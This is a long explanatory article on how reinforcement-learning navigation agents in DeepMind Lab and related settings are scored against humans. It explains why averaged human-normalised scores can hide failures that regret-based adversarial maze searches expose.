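# Do reinforcement learning agents reported as better than humans at navigation hold up on adversarially constructed tasks?

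## How navigation agents are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In navigation, a standard test of the method, the agent has to find a goal while perceiving only a small part of its surroundings at once. Since 2016 researchers have reported agents that match the scores of human players in simulated mazes, and a few that exceed them. Almost all of these reports use scores averaged over many runs. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which agents with human-level averages failed to find the goal. Both findings can hold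 for the same agent because of where the mazes come from and how researchers combine the scores.

### A maze task in DeepMind Lab

Many navigation results come from DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator built on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena and presented in *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016). *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) lists the simulator as no longer actively maintained, but the maze task that researchers built in it is still the easiest introduction to the subject. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used the version described below.

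The simulator places the agent at a random spot in a maze, facing a random direction. The agent receives a first-person colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and picks one of eight actions: turn a little, accelerate forwards, backwards or sideways, or turn while moving. The simulator advances and sends the next image only after the agent acts, so a slow program loses no time. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. Apples worth 1 point and strawberries worth 2 are scattered around the maze to encourage exploration.

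When the agent reaches the goal, the simulator moves it to a new starting place in the same maze and leaves the goal where it was, so the agent has to find it again. Each run, called an episode, lasts a fixed number of steps, 3,600 in the small mazes (5 by 10 cells) and 10,800 in the large ones (9 by 15). In simpler tasks, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or fails. The agent's score is the sum of the points it collected, so it scores well by searching efficiently once and then returning to the goal by a short route as many times as it can before the episode ends.

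An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward that follows. Researchers either add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps or discount them, so that later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

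Mirowski and colleagues did this search with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The network has two outputs, the policy and a running estimate of the reward still to come. After every 50 or 75 steps, the algorithm compares the reward received with the estimate. It then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Sixteen copies of the agent play in parallel, for up to 100 million simulator steps in all. Mirowski and colleagues also trained the network to predict the depth of the scene and to recognise places it had already visited, which made learning much faster on most of the mazes. Neither prediction earns points, so an agent that collects the same reward without forming anything like a map scores just as well.

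### Why memory matters

The agent sees only what is in front of it. Two corridors at opposite ends of a maze can look alike, and the goal is usually out of sight, so the current image does not determine where the agent is or what it should do. This is called partial observation. A policy that uses only the current image must choose actions with the same probabilities wherever the images match. Most navigation agents therefore include a recurrent network, commonly an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can retain some information about where the agent has been.

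The benefit of memory is clearest in a maze shaped like the letter I. The layout never changes, but the goal is hidden in an alcove at the end of one of four arms, and the arm changes from episode to episode. Mirowski and colleagues measured how long an agent took to reach the goal for the first time in an episode and how long it took on later visits. Their agent without memory took 9.3 seconds at first and 9.0 seconds afterwards, so finding the goal once barely helped it. An agent with an LSTM took 15.3 seconds at first and 3.2 seconds afterwards. Averaged over each design's five best training runs, the agent without memory scored 98 points and the LSTM agent scored 244.

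The memoryless agents did surprisingly well in mazes where the layout and goal stayed fixed throughout training. Mirowski and colleagues called the agents' performance competitive and suggested that the network may have stored a suitable reaction to each view in its weights, or learned to follow walls. Either strategy earns a good score in that maze without the agent exploring it and remembering what it found. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mazes it came from and whether the agent had trained in them.

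### Where the mazes come from

DeepMind Lab shipped with several kinds of navigation levels. In some, the layout and the goal never change, and in others the layout is fixed but the goal moves between episodes. In a level called random_maze, the simulator builds a new maze for each three-minute episode. Beattie and colleagues say the best policy for this level is to explore the maze quickly to learn its layout, then return to the goal as many times as possible.

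A task instance is one concrete task, such as a particular maze with its start and goal. An instance generator is a program that produces task instances at random. In the formal model used in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the generator draws an instance at the start of each episode, and that instance stays fixed until the episode ends.

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) used a common type of maze generator, based on depth-first search. In its textbook form, the generator starts from a solid block and digs from one cell to a random neighbour it has not yet reached, backing up whenever it gets stuck, until it has reached every cell. The resulting maze has exactly one route between any two cells. Such mazes have plenty of dead ends, but an agent trained only on them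 would never encounter a loop, an open hall or an empty room.

The designer of every generator chooses settings that determine how often each kind of instance occurs, including kinds that almost never occur. These frequencies are often not obvious. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which describes DeepMind's multi-purpose agent Gato, mentions 18 DeepMind Lab levels that build new maps for each episode. The levels differ in generator settings that control, among other things, which types of structure appear. *MazeExplorer*, a maze generator for a simulator based on the game Doom, guarantees that every maze has a solution. This matters when testing for failures, because missing an unreachable goal should not count as a navigation failure.

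The generator also lets researchers keep training and test instances separate. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers customarily trained and tested agents in the same environments. In CoinRun, a generated game they built, agents overfit even when the training set was surprisingly large, meaning they learned particulars of the training levels that did not carry over to new ones. A common arrangement since then is the one in Procgen, OpenAI's suite of generated games. A number called the seed completely determines each level, and agents train on 200 seeds and are tested on levels drawn from the full range.

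Dhiman and colleagues generated 1,100 maze maps, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and tested the agents on the remaining 100. Average reward on the unseen maps rose as the number of training maps increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. They also varied separately whether the start, the goal and the map were fixed or random, with tasks ranging from all three fixed to all three random. Agents trained and tested on a single map returned to a randomly placed goal faster than they had first found it. Agents trained on 1,000 maps showed no sign of doing so on unseen maps, even though they collected reward there.

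"Unseen" test mazes may come from the same generator as the training mazes, as the 100 test maps of Dhiman and colleagues did, or they may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the training generator could not produce them or almost never would. Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) used out-of-distribution tests in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*. Their maze agents trained in arenas of 11 by 11 and 21 by 21 units with the goal always in the northern half, and were tested in arenas of 15 by 15 and 27 by 27 with the goal in the southern half. The mazes are a modified version of a DeepMind Lab level called explore_goal_locations, and DeepMind's *Releases* (2020) include separate training and holdout versions of them. Over the whole suite of 13 memory tasks, only some of which involve navigation, their best agent averaged 92.9 in training, on a scale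 where random play is 0 and a human reference is 100. It averaged 56.2 and 52.6 on the two test conditions. These averages are not specific to mazes, but they give an idea of how much a score can depend on the choice of instances.

### Average case and worst case

Let V(π, x) be the expected score of a policy π on a task instance x. We use an expectation because an agent's score can vary between attempts at the same maze, since the policy chooses its actions partly at random and the simulator picks new starting places at random. Establishing that V(π, x) is low therefore takes repeated runs on the same maze, not one failed episode.

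The average-case performance of the policy is

J(π) = E[V(π, x)], with x drawn from the generator.

J is the agent's expected score on a maze, averaged over all the mazes the generator can produce and weighted by how often each occurs. Researchers estimate J by running the agent for a number of test episodes and taking the mean score. Mirowski and colleagues used 100 episodes for each agent they analysed in detail, although the layout was fixed and only the start and, in some levels, the goal varied.

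The worst-case performance over a set X of allowed instances is

W(π) = min V(π, x), taken over all x in X.

The value does not depend on how often the generator produces each maze. One bad maze in X determines it, whether that maze appears every other episode or once in a million.

Suppose, for example, that the score is simply success: 1 if the agent finds the goal before time runs out and 0 if it does not. An agent solves every maze that its generator makes, except for one kind, on which it always fails. That kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of the mazes. Then

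J(π) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999.

Suppose one agent solves every maze except a rare kind, one in every 1,000, on which it always fails. A second agent fails at random once in every 1,000 attempts, whatever the maze. Both have an average success rate of 99.9%, which is the usual measure, but the first agent's worst-case success rate is 0% and the second's is 99.9%. A user who needs the rare kind of maze solved would find the first agent useless and the second nearly perfect. A test of 100 random episodes would usually fail to tell them apart, because about nine times in ten it would contain no maze of the rare kind.

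The average also depends as much on the generator as on the agent. If a designer makes the bad kind 1 maze in 10, the first agent's average falls to 90% even though its network is unchanged. If the designer removes the bad kind altogether, the average rises to 100%. W depends on which mazes X contains, not on how often they appear. For this agent, W is 0% if X contains any maze of the bad kind and 100% otherwise. A worst-case figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the set is stated. If X includes unsolvable mazes, every agent's worst case is 0%.

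When the score is a total of points, an average can hide failures, because reaching the goal many times in one episode makes up for never reaching it in another. In the larger of the two mazes with a moving goal, one of the agents of Mirowski and colleagues averaged 109 points over 100 test episodes but never reached the goal in 21 of them, while another averaged 106 points and never reached the goal in 10. Points also make the minimum harder to interpret. In a large maze, even a perfect player can reach a distant goal only a few times, so a low V(π, x) may reflect the maze and not the agent.

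Training also usually optimizes an average, the expected return over the training instances, so a kind of maze that turns up once in 1,000 episodes contributes very little to the objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A policy of going to the corner earns nearly as much on average as a policy of going to the cheese, because their returns differ only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proposes training for the worst case instead, meaning the mazes where the policy's return falls furthest short of the best possible policy's.

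## What a report of human-level or better navigation measures

Researchers usually compare an agent with people by means of a single percentage, the human-normalised score. Let A be the agent's average score on a task, R the average score of random play and H the average score of a human reference. Then

human-normalised score = 100 × (A − R) / (H − R).

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. Subtracting R removes the points a player would get by acting at random, and dividing by H − R puts tasks with very different point totals on a common scale. In a research post, DeepMind (2020) described human performance as the typical baseline for doing "sufficiently well" on a task. An agent that scores 100% has matched whoever played for the human reference. Agents can score higher than that, and recruiting a stronger player would lower every agent's percentage even if the agents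 stayed the same.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) reports scores for a DeepMind Lab task in which the player repeatedly finds a goal in a small maze. Random play scores 7.7 points, the human reference is 267.5, and the paper's agent scored 252.5. The agent's human-normalised score is its gain over random play as a percentage of the human gain, which is 244.8 / 259.8, or 94.2%.

Another agent on the same task could score 300 points in nine out of ten mazes and zero in the rest. Its average would be 270 points and its human-normalised score 101.0%, slightly better than human. In the mazes where it fails, the same formula gives −3.0%, which is worse than random play. The overall score hides these failures because the formula averages the agent's points across all mazes before comparing them with the human's. The human's 267.5 is also an average, so it doesn't show how a person would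 have done in the mazes where the agent scored zero.

This happens with real agents too, at least when the average covers different games. Espeholt and colleagues trained one agent on 57 Atari games. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7%, and it scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, but very high percentages in a minority of games raised its mean to 176.9%.

### Mazes that the agent had trained in

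Mirowski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their agents were "approaching human-level performance" in 3D mazes. They compared the agents' scores with a professional game player's in four mazes: a small and a large one with a fixed goal, and a small and a large one where the goal moved between episodes. Each agent was trained and scored on the same maze, whose layout never changed, so no agent was tested on a layout it had not seen in training.

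With a fixed goal, the best agent design scored 125% of the human score in the small maze and 116% in the large one. With a moving goal, it scored 91% and 59%, respectively. These percentages are the agent's points divided by the human's, without first subtracting the score of random play. For example, the agent's 119 points in the small maze with a fixed goal imply a human score of about 95. If random play earns a few points, the formula above would raise the figures over 100% a little and lower the others. Each figure averages the best five of 64 training runs with different settings, so it shows how the design performs when training goes well.

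Agents outscored the human only in the fixed-goal results, which are also the hardest to interpret as evidence of navigation because even the memoryless agent reached 83% of the human score in the small maze. A person who scores well there has presumably learned the maze too.

The moving goal demands more of the agent, and maze size made a large difference. In the small maze, the best run of the leading design took 14.0 seconds to find the goal for the first time in an episode and 7.1 seconds on later visits. In the large maze it took 15.4 seconds and then 15.0, so having found the goal once saved it almost no time. This same agent failed to reach the goal in 21 of 100 episodes, which is not apparent from the 59% for its design.

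Mirowski and colleagues expected that tasks demanding more rapid memory, such as navigating newly generated mazes, would be difficult for their agents because the memory component had limited capacity.

### A new maze in every episode

Two years later, a different agent met that harder test. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*) based their work on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations and are thought to help it keep track of where it is. They trained a recurrent network to estimate an agent's position from its movements. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to respond in the hexagonal pattern typical of grid cells.

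They then built this network into a reinforcement learning agent. The agent stored that layer's activity whenever it reached the goal. From then on, its policy received both the stored pattern and the current one. Comparing the two gives the policy the direction and distance to the goal, which is enough to attempt a direct route or a shortcut.

The comparison with a human used two DeepMind Lab tasks, "goal-driven" and "goal-doors". In both, the simulator generated a maze on an 11 by 11 grid for each 90-second episode, with a new layout, wall textures and goal location. Each time the player reached the goal, they earned 10 points and were moved to a random place. In goal-doors, some doors opened or closed at random after each arrival, so the best route kept changing.

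The agent averaged 346.5 points in goal-driven, against 261 for the human, and 284.3 in goal-doors, against 240.5. Banino and colleagues wrote that agents of this design "surpassed" an expert human. DeepMind (2018) went further in its announcement, calling the performance "super-human".

The human in this comparison was one professional player, whom the paper's contribution list identifies as one of its authors. According to the supplement by Banino and colleagues, the player had 10 practice episodes in each task and then 20 test episodes, while the agent's average came from 100 episodes. Each episode had its own maze, so the human and the agent cannot have played the same set of mazes. The result compares their averages over mazes from the same generator.

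The agents and the human had very unequal amounts of practice. Agents trained on the version with doors for a billion simulator steps, or about 185,000 episodes. Banino and colleagues point this out and add that the human brought a lifetime of navigational experience. They say it is difficult to draw concrete conclusions from the relative scores and offer the human score as a broad comparison. The agent also received its own velocity from the simulator, which someone watching a screen would normally have to judge from the picture.

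An average of 346.5 means the agent reached the goal about 35 times in 90 seconds, or once every 2.6 seconds, while the player reached it about 26 times. Only the first arrival in each episode requires finding a goal whose location is unknown. Nearly all the points come from getting back to the goal quickly, so some of the agent's lead may be due to faster and more precise steering.

The agent probably didn't fail completely in any of the 100 test episodes of the goal-driven task. Banino and colleagues report an effect size of 4.00 for the difference from the human. If that is the usual measure, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the episode scores, the standard deviation was about 21 points. A single score of zero would have made it larger. So the agent seems to have been consistent on randomly drawn mazes, an achievement that its average alone would not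 show. But 100 episodes without a complete failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and they give no information about mazes that the generator would almost never produce.

Banino and colleagues did test the agent beyond the training generator. They ran it in larger mazes with doors, on an 11 by 17 grid, where it averaged 366.5 points, compared with 284.3 earlier. These episodes lasted 210 seconds instead of 90, so the agent earned points at a little over half its earlier rate. Longer distances may account for much of the drop. They also designed two mazes by hand, modelled on experiments with rodents, in which a shorter route opened up during the episode. The agent took the shortcut in both. Banino and colleagues chose these mazes to find out whether the agent could use shortcuts, and did not search for layouts that would defeat it. They report no human scores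 for the larger mazes or the shortcut mazes.

### Thirty tasks in one number

Many later papers measure agents on DMLab-30, a suite of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that Espeholt and colleagues introduced. Mazes are only part of it. Other tasks involve following written instructions, collecting fruit in natural-looking landscapes, playing laser tag and repeating classic psychology experiments. The headline figure is the mean capped human-normalised score,

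(1/N) × Σ min[1, (s − r) / (h − r)],

where s, r and h are the agent's, random and human scores on one task, and the sum runs over all N tasks. The cap means that an agent at 300% on a task gets the same credit as one at 100%. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the reason: without it, an agent could exploit its faster-than-human reactions on a few tasks and raise its average for the whole suite.

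The cap stops a very high score on one task from making up for a low score on another. But within each task, s is an uncapped average over episodes, so the agent from the earlier example, with 300 points in most mazes and none in the rest, would get the maximum capped score.

The first IMPALA agents reached 49.4% overall on this measure, well below human level, but did much better in the mazes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) later listed scores for an IMPALA agent after 10 billion steps and for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, after 100 million. The table below shows these scores for four maze tasks, along with the reference scores of Espeholt and colleagues and the human-normalised percentages calculated from those references. In the "obstructed" tasks, doors block some of the routes.

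| Task | Random | Human | IMPALA, 2018 | IMPALA, 10 billion steps | Dreamer, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal locations, small | 7.7 | 267.5 | 252.5 (94%) | 482.0 (183%) | 372.8 (141%) |
| Goal locations, large | 3.1 | 194.5 | 125.3 (64%) | 316.0 (163%) | 116.7 (59%) |
| Obstructed goals, small | 6.8 | 206.0 | 188.8 (91%) | 372.0 (183%) | 224.6 (109%) |
| Obstructed goals, large | 2.6 | 119.5 | 71.0 (59%) | 102.0 (85%) | 52.8 (43%) |

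The later IMPALA agent scores far above the human reference on three of the four tasks, and the claim of a better-than-human average looks well supported there. It scores below human level on the fourth, the large obstructed mazes. Dreamer beats the human reference in both kinds of small maze but scores roughly half as much as the reference in both kinds of large maze.

The same split appears in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose best agent scored 137.7% in the small goal-location mazes and 90.7% in the large ones. These figures come from the last 5% of training, not from a separate test. Whether this agent is "better than human at mazes" depends on how the two scores are combined. Their mean is 114.2%, or 95.4% if each score is capped at 100%.

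These comparisons include little information about human performance. Espeholt and colleagues' table lists one human score per task, without the spread or the number of players, so readers can't tell whether the human score in the large mazes reflects steady performance or a mix of very good and very bad episodes.

The agents' scores are based on more data. Espeholt and colleagues ran 500 test episodes per task. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses the same number and reports that average scores vary more in DeepMind Lab than in Atari games. Five hundred episodes is a sensible number for estimating an average but small for finding rare failures. If a kind of maze comes up once in 1,000 episodes on average, about six in ten tests of that length would not include it.

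### Three champions on one track

In drone racing, the agent and the humans competed directly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a real quadcopter using only its onboard sensors and computer. Swift estimates the drone's position by combining motion sensing with a neural network that detects the racing gates, and it matches the detected gates to a map of the track. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation then turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

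A policy trained only in simulation flies a real drone badly because the simulator gets the physics and the sensor errors slightly wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the drone around the actual race track, measured how reality differed from the simulator, added those differences to the simulation and continued training. This adapted the policy to the track on which it would later race.

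That track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres. The opponents were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. They had a week to practise on the track. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the first to complete three laps won.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races: 5 of 9 against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. A fair coin would produce 15 or more heads in 25 tosses about one time in five, so the race results show that Swift can compete with these pilots but not that it is the better racer. The evidence that Swift is faster is stronger. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human time, and over more than 300 laps per contestant, its lap times were lower on average and varied less. However,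 Kaufmann and colleagues note that the human pilots decided lap by lap whether to push for speed, while Swift always did.

Swift gained time on the humans at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, and in tight turns, but even on this one track it was not faster on every segment. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. The policy does not take the opponent into account, so Swift flies just as aggressively with a safe lead as when it is behind.

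Kaufmann and colleagues describe conditions under which Swift would do worse than a person. Human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift never trained for that. People also cope with changes in lighting, whereas Swift's perception can fail if the track looks different than it did in training. Each side also had equipment advantages. Swift had motion sensors, while a pilot on the ground cannot feel the drone move. Its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. The pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

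Racing is also a narrower task than navigating the mazes, because the route is known in advance and the difficulty is flying it fast. We can't infer from the results on this track how well Swift would fly on another one, let alone whether it could find its way to a goal in an unfamiliar building.

### A better average, a win, or a better result everywhere

Saying an agent is better than humans at navigation can mean that it has a higher average score, wins contests against them, or does better on every instance. These claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

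A higher average means that J is larger for the agent than for the human. Banino and colleagues have evidence of this for two generators and one human player, and there is also evidence of it for the later DMLab-30 agents in several kinds of maze. The human can still average higher than the agent when the mazes get larger, as happened with Dreamer.

An agent beats an opponent by finishing ahead more often than not, by any margin, so the winner can have the lower average. Suppose a person scores 100 in every maze, while an agent scores 90 in eight of ten mazes and 200 in the other two. The agent averages 112 but loses eight of the ten contests. Or suppose a racing drone finishes in 20 seconds in six of ten races and crashes in the other four, while its opponent always takes 21 seconds. The drone wins 60% of the races, but most people would choose the opponent to deliver a parcel.

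The claim that an agent does better than humans on every instance is much stronger than the claim that it does better on average. It requires that, for every x in a stated set X, the agent's expected score V(π, x) be at least as high as the human's on that same x. The agent's average is then at least as high for any generator that draws only from X, however it weights the instances. But an agent can have a much higher average and still score worse on some instances. None of the comparisons above establishes the stronger claim, and the researchers did not set out to establish it. Mirowski and colleagues tested a handful of layouts, Swift raced on a single track, and the scores in the generated mazes are averages that nobody compared maze by maze.

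The claim that an agent navigates at least as well as people is easier to disprove than to prove, because one maze where a person reliably does better is enough. The simple mazes in which Ruderman and colleagues' agents failed are candidates, but using them as counterexamples requires human scores on the same mazes.

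## What counts as an adversarially constructed task

An adversarial instance is a valid, solvable instance of a task, found by searching for instances on which the agent does badly. A maze that the agent fails is a useful counterexample only if it is a fair test. A maze with the goal walled off is not a fair test, because every agent would fail it.

The word "adversarial" describes the search for tasks on which the agent fails, and doesn't imply that anyone wishes the agent harm. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that adversarial testing also covers failures that arise naturally, for example because an agent generalises poorly.

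### The four parts of the definition

The definition starts with a set of allowed instances, which determines what the search may change. In the navigation experiments in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the search could choose the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles on a grid, but not how the agent moves or how far it can see. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) restricts its tests to starting configurations, so the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action.

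A validity rule then determines which settings make a proper example of the task. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested an agent that parks a car in a lot with 20 spaces. A configuration is valid only if the target space is empty and the car starts near the lot but far enough from the parked cars to manoeuvre. In their driving task, a valid track can't cross itself or turn by more than 170 degrees. To exclude trivial tracks, it must also have at least three curves, including one of at least 120 degrees.

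A task is solvable if some policy can complete it. Biagiola and Tonella say that developers design the validity constraints to ensure this. That is easy to believe for the parking task, but less obvious for their third task, in which a simulated humanoid robot has to stay upright. A starting configuration for the robot is valid if every joint position and velocity is within 0.03 of a reference value. The robot can probably recover from such small deviations, but meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee it.

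A maze task is solvable only if there is an open route to the goal and the agent has enough time to follow it. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a maze benchmark for language models, guarantees a route by building every maze as a tree, with exactly one path between any two open cells. *AMAGO* (2023), which trained agents to visit a series of goals in random mazes, notes that some combinations of layout and goals are impossible within a fixed time limit. It used a tree-search program to find safe limits, and settled on 400 steps for mazes of 15 by 15 cells and 1,000 for mazes of 30 by 30.

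Finally, the search has to use the agent's performance. It can run the agent on each candidate or use a failure predictor, a learned model that estimates how likely the agent is to fail on a candidate without running the agent. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, uses a predictor to choose candidates and then runs the agent on them.

Lin and colleagues' method finds failures without meeting this last condition. Before testing, a person identifies the settings that make the task difficult, such as a taxi passenger whose destination is far from the pick-up point. The method then tests those settings more heavily but still covers the whole range, partly because earlier work had shown that an agent can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. It doesn't use the agent's results to choose the tests, so a different agent would face the same ones. An adversarial instance is always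 adversarial to a particular agent and may not defeat others.

### Related tests that don't meet the definition

The best-known adversarial examples in machine learning are altered images. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a neural network classifies correctly with over 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, makes the network classify it as a race car with the same confidence. The same kind of attack works on reinforcement learning agents. Liang, Sun and colleagues study policies whose input an attacker can alter within a fixed limit in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Such an attack gives the agent a false picture of the maze without changing the maze itself. In an adversarially constructed maze, the agent fails even though its picture of the maze is accurate.

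A hostile opponent differs from an adversarial maze because it acts during the episode, whereas the maze is complete before the agent's first move and does not react to the agent. Dennis and colleagues tested such an opponent in one experiment with a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A second network applied extra forces to the robot's joints at every step. When they trained this network only to lower the robot's reward and let it use its full strength, the reward fell to zero and stayed there.

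Researchers also test agents under changed conditions without searching for the changes that do the most damage. Faulkner and colleagues, for example, moved the goal to the southern half of the arena. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, similarly tested failure predictors on parking spaces missing from the predictors' training data and on roads with unusually high total curvature. Such results describe typical performance under new conditions, but an agent could do well on nearly all the new instances and still fail badly on a few that a search would find.

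An agent may also score low because a task is hard for everyone, but such a score reveals little about the agent. Distinguishing this from the agent's own failure requires knowing how well a better player could have done.

### Why a low score is a bad target

Searching for failures by looking for the instance with the lowest expected score, V(π, x), can turn up impossible tasks, because making a task impossible is the easiest way to lower the score. Dennis and colleagues found that a program trained to minimise their agent's score built mazes with unreachable goals.

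Regret is a better target. It is the best score achievable on an instance minus the score the agent gets there:

regret(π, x) = max V(π′, x) − V(π, x),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a player scores close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly, less for reaching it slowly, and 0 for not reaching it at all. The table compares three mazes.

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
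|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A search for the lowest score ranks the sealed maze and the simple maze equally, because the agent scores 0 in both. The agent's regret is high only in the simple maze. It is zero in the sealed maze, where nobody could have done better, and small in the long maze, where even a perfect player needs a lot of time.

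Removing the unsolvable mazes would fix the problem in this table, but not in general. Suppose there are two solvable mazes. In a very long one, the best possible score is 0.1 and the agent gets 0.08. In a short one, the best possible score is 1 and the agent gets 0.2. A search for the lowest score picks the very long maze, even though the agent's regret is only 0.02 there, compared with 0.8 in the short one.

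Selecting mazes for high regret also favours simple ones. Dennis and colleagues explain that when the score rewards speed, regret is highest on the easiest task that the agent fails and another player solves, because the other player finishes easier tasks sooner and so scores more.

However, the best possible score is usually unknown, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out, so researchers approximate it. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the first, ran both several times in each maze, and subtracted the first agent's average score from the second agent's best. This difference is close to zero in a sealed maze, as it should be, but also in a solvable maze that defeats both agents. A search that uses it can therefore miss failures the agents share.

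Even an exact value of regret can be misleading when the agent can't see the whole maze. Beukman and colleagues give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, but one has the goal on the left and the other has it on the right. Turning towards the goal scores 1 and turning away from it scores −1. The best possible score is 1 in each maze, because a policy for that maze alone can always turn the correct way. But an agent that doesn't know which maze it is in can only guess, so it scores 0 on average and has a regret of 1. Always turning left is no better, because it lowers the regret to 0 in one maze but raises it to 2 in the other.

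*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses "irreducible" to describe regret that no policy can remove. A safer way to show that a failure reflects a weakness of the agent is therefore to compare the agent with a player who gets the same observations and hasn't seen the maze before. That player could be a person or an agent from another training run, but not a route planner that has the map.

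### Inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers disagree about whether the search for adversarial tasks may produce tasks that could not have occurred in training. Biagiola and Tonella write that Ruderman and colleagues' search produces mazes that were impossible under the training distribution. They contrast it with their own tool, which keeps every configuration within the validity constraints used in training.

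If a task stays within the constraints of the training generator, the agent could have met it in training, so its failure is hard to excuse. Outside those constraints, almost any agent will fail at something, and the result may only show that the agent never had a chance to learn it. But the constraints are often arbitrary, which is a reason to test beyond them. An agent trained only on tree-shaped mazes has never been in an empty room, but few people would accept that as a reason for getting lost in one. The buildings where someone might use a navigation agent don't come from its training generator either.

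I think the search for adversarial tasks should extend beyond those a particular generator can produce when the claim under test is that an agent can navigate, but should stay within them when the claim is about the agent's score on that generator.

 The two claims need different test sets, and a report of failures should state which set the search used.

An instance can obey the constraints and still be rare. Dennis and colleagues tested agents in a layout called Four Rooms, which has an ordinary number of blocks but a simple arrangement that random placement is unlikely to produce. They call this a within-distribution test, but it may be out-of-distribution under the definition used here, which includes instances the generator would almost never produce. Xu and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" even more broadly. For two of their out-of-distribution sets, they drew random starting poses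 for the humanoid and kept the 20% or 5% with the most unusual torso height. If the poses came from the training generator, the agent would have met the rarer kind in about one in 20 training episodes.

Out-of-distribution instances aren't necessarily difficult, either. Dennis and colleagues also tested agents on mazes with block counts outside the training range. They expected these mazes to be easy, and agents trained with every method they compared did well.

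If an agent fails on a maze from the training distribution, it hasn't fully learned the task it trained on, and its average already includes such failures, however little they contribute. An agent with any average, even 100%, can still fail on a maze that the generator can't produce. That failure shows that the agent's ability depends on some feature of the training mazes, which limits how far the average applies elsewhere.

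In both cases, finding a failure does not show how often failures happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues treat searching for failures and estimating their probability as separate problems in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

### Borderline cases

A maze far larger than any the agent saw in training can still count as an adversarial instance, since some agents cope with larger mazes. The agent in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found more than 90% of the targets in mazes larger than any in its training, including mazes of 21 by 21 cells, where it had 4,500 steps. A large maze counts as adversarial if the stated set includes mazes of that size, the time limit allows a solution, and a search picked it because the agent did poorly there. If the researchers simply made every maze bigger, they ran an ordinary test under changed conditions. In both cases, regret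 should be measured with the same time limit for every player, because a limit that suits small mazes can make a large one impossible.

A fault in the simulator is harder to classify. Suppose the agent gets stuck whenever it touches a certain corner. If the corner blocks the only route, the maze doesn't count, because it is unsolvable in practice even though its plan shows an open path. If a careful player can avoid the corner, the maze is solvable and the agent's regret is real, but the failure is better evidence about the simulator than about the agent's navigation. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as behaviour inconsistent with a system's intended function, and by that definition the bug is in the simulator. It makes sense to exclude such corners through the validity rule, or to repair the fault and run the agent again.

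The last case is a maze in which the agent fails half the time. If other players with the same observations always succeed, this is a serious weakness, with a regret of 0.5 when success scores 1. But if every player must guess between two identical corridors and has time to try only one, a 50% failure rate is the best anyone can do.

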